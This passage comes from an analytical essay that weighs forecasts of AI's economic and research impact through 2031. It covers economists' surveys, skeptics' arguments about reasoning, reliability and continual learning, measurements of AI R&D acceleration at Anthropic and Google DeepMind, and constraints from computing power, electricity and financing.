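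The formula assumes the steps are fixed. METR's formula for research speedups gives larger speedups because it assumes people can switch to methods that use more of the work that has become more productive. If 30% of the work becomes ten times as productive, METR's formula gives an overall speedup of 2x, and if it becomes a thousand times as productive, nearly 8x. In drug development, cheaper discovery might let companies choose better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials. Someone who expects many such substitutions should expect much larger effects from the same AI.

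The same reasoning applies within a single job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's World Bank slides cite projections that radiology will keep growing for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. In a September 2026 note, he predicted that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential. He therefore expects that even automating every task in most office jobs wouldn't cause an abrupt change. There is a similar dispute over whether engineers will always have to do some of the coding by hand. If AI becomes able to do the work in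 between too, people will no longer be a bottleneck.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how widely companies would use it.

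The economists didn't expect AI to stall. On average they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. But the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–2029, hardly more than the recent 2.4%. Assuming rapid progress raised that to only 3.3%. The median forecasts for mid-century are further apart:

| Group | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Labor force participation, 2050 | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
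|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and aging will lower it with or without AI. Karger and colleagues estimate that in the economists' rapid scenario, AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. The economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6% in that scenario, which implies that most of the people who lost those jobs would leave the labor force instead of looking for other work.

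These would be big changes, but all of them have precedents. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers have considered possible. Still, an economy growing at the AI experts' 5.3% a year doubles in 13 years, while one growing at 2.5% takes 28.

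The economists most often explained why they expected so little by citing the slow and uneven spread of earlier technologies. Many also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. The participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the spread in their growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about the level of AI for only 0.3%. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), whom Karger and colleagues quote and who had concluded that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

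That last figure partly follows from how little growth the economists expected AI to add. If someone thinks rapid progress would raise growth by less than one percentage point, increasing its probability from 5% to 50% adds only about 0.4 points to their overall forecast. If they think it would raise growth by 20 points, the same change adds nine points. The sample may also have included few people with views that extreme, and the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which could have pulled answers toward those rates. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the figure that AI's abilities hardly matter to the wider debate.

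The economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower estimate in 2024. According to Karger and colleagues, he expected AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output beyond what extra labor and capital explain), or about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks AI could affect by how much AI would save on them. He concluded that most of these tasks were of low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both. Aghion and Bunel (2024) started from estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times as much.

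Acemoglu's number is a useful early forecast because it is definite, but the statistics may never confirm it. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, and an extra 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. An extra full point, sustained for several years, would be easy to see and would be strong evidence against his estimate. The median economist in the survey expected productivity growth of 1.2% a year in 2025–2029. If AI accounts for half of the increase from about 1%, its contribution would exceed Acemoglu's estimate.

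### Use, profits and revenue in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access to AI as evidence that it has changed how people work. They say that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In his slides, Narayanan notes that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours.

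More people use AI now, though many companies still don't. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 article in Fortune, cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. These surveys count people and firms, so they are a poor measure of how much work AI does. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to assist with about 10% of work hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024.

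The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Karger and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something other than AI adoption may have caused at least part of the fall.

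By contrast, the AI companies' own sales have grown quickly. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, sooner than nearly all forecasters had expected. The number of users has also grown well past the figures Narayanan and Kapoor cited in 2025, when they pointed out that ChatGPT had taken only two months to reach 100 million users but then about a year to reach 200 million. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

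Both sets of figures can be right. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. A few industries, especially software, can buy a lot of AI while the average firm buys almost none. But revenue can't keep growing this fast for long without the other figures changing too. If it tripled every year, it would reach $900 billion by July 2028, about 3% of today's US output. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much if most of them still saw no effect on their profits.

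### Would fast progress look different yet?

People who expect fast progress reply that they didn't predict dramatic economic statistics for 2026 either. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence they expect, in which AI first automates the research that produces better AI, then most digital and physical work, and only then changes everyday life. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors." It would hardly show up in a national survey of profits. When the AI 2027 team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025." The fast scenario also leaves much of that year looking ordinary to most people outside the AI companies.

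The reply is fair, but it makes the fast view harder to test from outside. In his September note, Narayanan offers software engineering as an earlier indication. AI now writes nearly all of the code for many teams. He argues that these teams ship somewhat faster but still need engineers, and that it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects AI research to go the same way as AI takes over more of its tasks. He also warns that researchers who all rely on similar models may converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances more slowly. Someone who expects fast progress could answer that the automation isn't finished, and that results at 95% automation don't show what would happen at 100%.

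Even growth figures for the whole decade might not show which view is right. If the US economy grew by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2028 and then by an extraordinary 10% in 2029, because AI had taken over much of the work, growth would average only about 4% over the five years. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance to average growth at least that high, without assuming rapid AI progress. A forecast for 2029 alone would test the two views much better.

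## The case that current methods lack general ability

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly. Other skeptics doubt it, because they think today's AI lacks something that more data and bigger models won't supply. Today's AI is built around the large language model (LLM), which developers first train to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and then train further on particular tasks.

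The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that systems like today's learn statistical patterns without forming a dependable record of facts or a good model of how the world works. They do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In a keynote reported by R&D World, he said he had written about this weakness in 1998 and had seen it repeatedly since. He also said that AI's improvement with size is only an observed trend and can end, as Moore's law did. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that high test scores aren't evidence of general intelligence, which they take to mean coping with unfamiliar settings.

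Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gives a reason why scale might never be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, believe the world is vastly more complex than any AI or simulator. Any AI's picture of it is therefore only approximate, and the AI has to keep correcting that picture. Sutton thinks LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

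The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has graded his own technology predictions every year since 2018, stresses physical skill. Human hands depend on touch, and nobody has nearly as much touch data as the text that LLMs learn from. He also expects many years to pass between a good demonstration and a robot that works dependably for customers. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University experiment with a block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The best robot-control model built on an LLM solved it 34% of the time with three blocks and never with four. A hybrid that included a conventional planning program solved it 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four. However, a planning program has a natural advantage on a puzzle with exact rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks such as folding laundry.

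These arguments are connected. Training data is finite, and the world keeps producing situations that weren't in it. An AI that can neither reason through a new situation nor learn from it will stay unreliable at any size. But whether AI can reason about new problems, whether it can become reliable and whether it can keep learning are separate questions, and the evidence from 2026 is different for each. In July, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

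### Reasoning about new problems

In February 2026, Marcus still called reasoning one of the core problems in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, citing a review from Caltech and Stanford that cataloged many kinds of failure. Three months later, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the first somewhat famous problem to be solved by an LLM. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

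The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proved the right statement and ran it through several independent checkers.

AI built on LLMs can therefore solve problems whose solutions weren't in its training data. A skeptic can still say that it only recombines existing ideas. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found some support for this in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He said the proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. At first glance, he thought the November proof was quite different. In October, OpenAI's model also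 disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true. This result is also hard to explain as imitation, because an AI that could only echo its training data would be unlikely to refute something that most writers in that data accepted.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI couldn't have found it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge credits both himself and Claude in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting and steered the work toward a similar setting for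 the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, making dozens of suggestions that astonished him. The hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude had failed to prove it in an earlier attempt, after an Anthropic employee challenged it to try, but unexpectedly raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

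Marcus also points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years writing. He has long favored combining neural networks with conventional software in this way. Because of that reliance, their work doesn't refute claims about the limits of LLMs on their own, but companies can combine LLMs with other software too. If an LLM with a proof checker can settle the Riemann hypothesis, the limits of an LLM without one are a poor guide to what AI will do by 2030.

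### Reliability on easy questions

AI that proves famous theorems still makes mistakes that a child wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to test whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

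The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less on visual problems than on text. Given four chances, these models got at least one answer right in every group, so they mostly seem to have the necessary ability but not to use it every time.

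Random errors alone would explain much of the drop from 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Small error rates matter even more in long jobs. An AI that does each step correctly 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes has only a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without one. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Coding agents can do better because they run tests and fix what fails, but they lose that advantage in work where nothing reveals an error.

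The exam also makes AI look worse than a random set of easy questions would. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it means the 86% doesn't measure AI's reliability at everyday tasks.

The results don't support the stronger claim that nobody can make such systems reliable. Consistency scores for 12 representative models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so some versions of the same basic technology are far more dependable than others. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress over six months. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, concedes that current AI is "very jagged" and struggles with some basic tasks. According to R&D World, he expects that within a couple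 of years AI will be able to handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though it may still be uneven.

### Learning on the job

The skeptics' strongest argument is that AI can't keep learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is difficult. A model stores what it knows in the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Training on something new changes those strengths and can wipe out older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies therefore train models before release, and a user's correction during a conversation doesn't change the model itself.

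Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He didn't say what would count as satisfying, so the prediction is hard to score. In October, Sutton and Javed still treated the problem as unsolved in current models, though they called forgetting "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. So even Sutton thinks AI is missing a method, which someone might find at any time.

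AI companies may also be able to manage without it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out their reasoning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that new employees aren't worth their cost for the first six months. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window (the material it can take into account at once), it could use that experience without any change to its connections. By Patel's figure, training an LLM takes about a million times as much data as a person needs, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

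It is unclear whether a very long context can replace real learning. A model can look up a customer's preferences in its notes, but a person who has practiced a skill for six months has usually gained more than they could write down. If AI systems become able to learn on the job, progress could speed up sharply, because thousands of copies could pool their experience.

### Why training favors checkable tasks

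Marcus says he went on record in 2024, before any of these proofs, with the narrower claim that methods relying on automatic checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The results of 2026 fit this claim well, and the way companies train models explains why.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

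1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A proof checker finds the successful attempts automatically, so even a model that is nearly always wrong can learn from them and improve. If the task is instead to write a business plan, and an expert needs an hour to judge each one, grading 300 plans takes 300 hours. Experts will also disagree about which plans are good, and it may take years to find out which ones work.

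Sutton similarly thinks discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping those that work, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In his view, an LLM alone only produces variations. He accepts that systems that add a way of evaluating the results, such as Claude Code in programming, can make true discoveries.

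Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a company can run thousands of attempts at once on identical copies of it. Ordering an item from a website is easy to check but hard to grind, because Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout, and realistic copies of websites take a lot of labor to build. He thinks this is an underrated reason why AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. If he is right, progress should be quick wherever someone builds a good simulator, and slow in work that can't be replayed, such as negotiating a merger.

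### Does the skill carry over?

According to Patel, AI companies are betting that a model that practices millions of checkable tasks will learn general habits of problem-solving, such as working for weeks on an unclear task despite errors. The Riemann proof is some evidence for this. Lean could check the finished argument, but Alpöge and Claude had to judge for themselves which unproven ideas were worth pursuing. By Alpöge's account, Claude chose well many times.

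Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The analogy is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers legal questions. But leading models' failures at open-ended work are direct evidence of a gap in their abilities. METR's staff found the AI-designed evaluations useless, and Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected the AI research papers.

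The gap even shows up within mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean proof published alongside it and found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A computer had checked the Lean proof, but there was no comparable check that the paper described the same argument.

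None of this shows whether skill at checkable tasks fails to carry over to open-ended work or carries over with a delay. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had revealed so little about its methods and failure rate that outsiders couldn't tell whether the results were a step toward AGI. A company could test whether the skill carries over by giving a model extra training only on mathematics and code, then having experts blindly compare its open-ended work from before and after that training.

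Fast progress may not require much carryover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Much of AI research does produce a number, such as a new training method's score. But large experiments are too expensive for a model to practice on thousands of them, and the choice of which to run is hard to score. By Patel's standard, the research taste that matters most in the AI Futures Project's second stage is only partly grindable.

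### What each claim predicts for 2027 to 2031

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which skeptics name something AI can't do, AI does it, and they name something else. Written predictions make it harder to switch examples this way. In 2025, Marcus wrote that anyone who sees LLMs as a direct route to AGI that could transform society for the good is "kidding themselves". No event would clearly refute this, since people could keep disagreeing about what counts as a direct route. His bet on ten specific tasks is much easier to settle.

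The table turns each claim into a prediction that could fail. The thresholds are illustrative, and the skeptics haven't endorsed them.

| Claim about AI built on LLMs | Prediction | Holds through the end of |
|---|---|---|
| It can't reason in new ways | A panel of number theorists, named in advance, finds no important new concept in the Riemann proof | 2027 |
| It gains most where a program can check answers | On tasks that take people equally long, AI's success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher when a program can grade the work than when experts must | 2028 |
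| It can't be made reliable | No model is consistently right on 99% of question groups in a new exam of easy questions | 2029 |
| It can't learn continually | Over six months in an office job, AI improves less than half as much as newly hired people do | 2030 |
| It can't master physical work | No robot on sale can clear a table and load the dishwasher in nine out of ten homes it hasn't seen before | 2031 |

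Whoever writes the new exam has to choose the questions without first checking which ones models get wrong, or models will fail questions on it however good AI becomes. The learning test measures improvement on the job, so a model with a very long context window could pass it even if its weights never change. That is the right standard for forecasting AI's effect on jobs, though Sutton might say that such a model still hasn't learned.

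Some of these predictions, if they came true, would also weaken the case for fast progress more than others. If robots still couldn't load a dishwasher in 2031, that would barely affect the case for automated AI research. Careless errors by models in 2029 would weaken it more, because companies would still need people to check the models' experiments. The 20-point gap could last through 2028 without slowing AI research much, as long as the work that holds researchers up is work a program can check.

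## How fast AI research is speeding up, and whether computing power can keep growing

Forecasts for the next five years depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Published estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because they measure different things. Some are based on timing a programmer on a single task, some on asking staff how much more they get done, and others on the share of work that AI leads or how quickly a company's models improve. Only the last measure is close to what forecasters need, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

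### Timing programmers

METR ran a randomized trial of AI use by software developers in the spring of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced developers of major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers made their estimates before the draw, METR could use them to correct for differences in task difficulty.

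In a study of software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that it couldn't yet explain the gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared using the tools to repeatedly pressing a button that has a 1% chance of solving the whole problem, which he said is more fun than doing the work.

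METR started a larger trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero effect. The AI Futures Project treats these uplifts, about 1.2x and 1.04x, as low estimates.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. If a developer had nine tasks that each took ten hours by hand and nine hours with AI, plus one that took 20 hours by hand and two with AI, the speedup across all ten would be 1.33x. Without the last task, the measured speedup would be only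 1.11x. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favor AI. The correction extrapolates from developers who took part, so it can't rule out much larger gains among those who didn't. Still, the result makes a fourfold gain look unlikely for the typical open-source developer in late 2025.

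### Asking the staff

Fourfold is what Anthropic's own staff reported a few months later. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The AI Futures Project's geometric mean of 4x, which it dates to April, may come from the same poll. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using the company's best unreleased model put their gain at about 12x, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

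METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons, which are that people put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and that one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

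Wishful thinking could explain part of the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. The developers in the first trial believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimates of 4x and 12x would fall to 2.8x and 8.4x. That factor may well have changed since 2025, but it would have to be more than twice as large to bring 4x down to the 1.2x of the second trial.

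Most of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing different people doing different work. The first trial tested early-2025 models on mature projects that the developers knew very well. Anthropic's staff have stronger models than the public does, and they have reorganized their work around them. A trial also fixes the task in advance, while people answering a survey think about everything they got done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the benefit was worth less than four years of an engineer's time. The March poll asked people to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, but that is hard to imagine accurately.

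### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. Checking the code has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

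A shortage of chips can also hold research back long before AI does all the coding. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its staff can write the code for 80. If AI lets them write code ten times as fast, they can still run only 100 experiments, an increase of 25%.

Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses what to try next in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The higher score is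 evidence that AI's judgment improved over those five months, but it hadn't caught up with the researchers'.

In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

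### What the companies report

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the Epoch AI scale used for these figures, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

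The 26% figure describes who does the work and is weak evidence about speed. If AI did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time supervising it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for producing such figures, and that using AI to rate AI's work has risks.

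Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index to near-full automation by the end of 2027. Two readings are too few to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-curve through the same points reaches about 92%. The next few readings will therefore be informative, at least about how much of the work AI does.

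The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which changed many forecasts in November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

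METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate if the overall pace has doubled, or to 1.24 times if the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old rate.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling for the company. METR's formula for research speedups can take the work of people and AI as one input and chips as the other. If that work grows twelvefold while chips stay fixed, research doubles in speed when the work has a weight of 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2, but nobody has measured the weight well.

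METR lists weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. The unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't examine them.

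Anthropic's own statements have been more cautious. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR thought the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact speedup was hard to determine.

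Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, which seems at first to contradict this, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but AI agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. The report relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff and an internal index built from 92 tests.

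That index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, but the newer rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, at the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic. A few months of data can't distinguish a modest acceleration from none, so the two companies' results are compatible. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

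In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered. He may also have meant that AI now does much of the work behind each gain, which could be true even if the gains aren't coming any faster. He gave no number, so his remark is hard to compare with the report.

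### Computing power, electricity and borrowing

METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Good ideas get harder to find, and much of AI's progress comes from using more computing power, which AI can't yet supply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of progress comes from growth in computing power and half from better methods. The table shows the resulting pace, where 1 is the pace before AI began to help:

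| Growth in computing power | Methods improve at the old pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Falls to half the rate | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Stops | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If computing power and better methods each contribute half of AI progress, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast. If computing power stopped growing, tripling the rate at which methods improve would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as before, and probably less, since researchers need chips to find better methods.

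Computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents, though Epoch expects this growth to slow. AI companies may therefore find it easier to add AI agents that do research than to add experiments for them to run.

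Computing power can keep growing only if factories make enough chips and power companies supply enough electricity to run them. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If such a site's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, it would need more than five gigawatts by late 2029. Companies could spread the load over several sites, but they would still need as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but Epoch AI estimates that one of its largest AI data centers, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

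Money may be the first limit on the growth of computing power. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year requires spending to rise about 18-fold in five years. If bond issues rose in proportion, they would exceed $5 trillion a year, about 18% of today's US output. Investors would probably not lend that much unless AI was already earning enormous sums.

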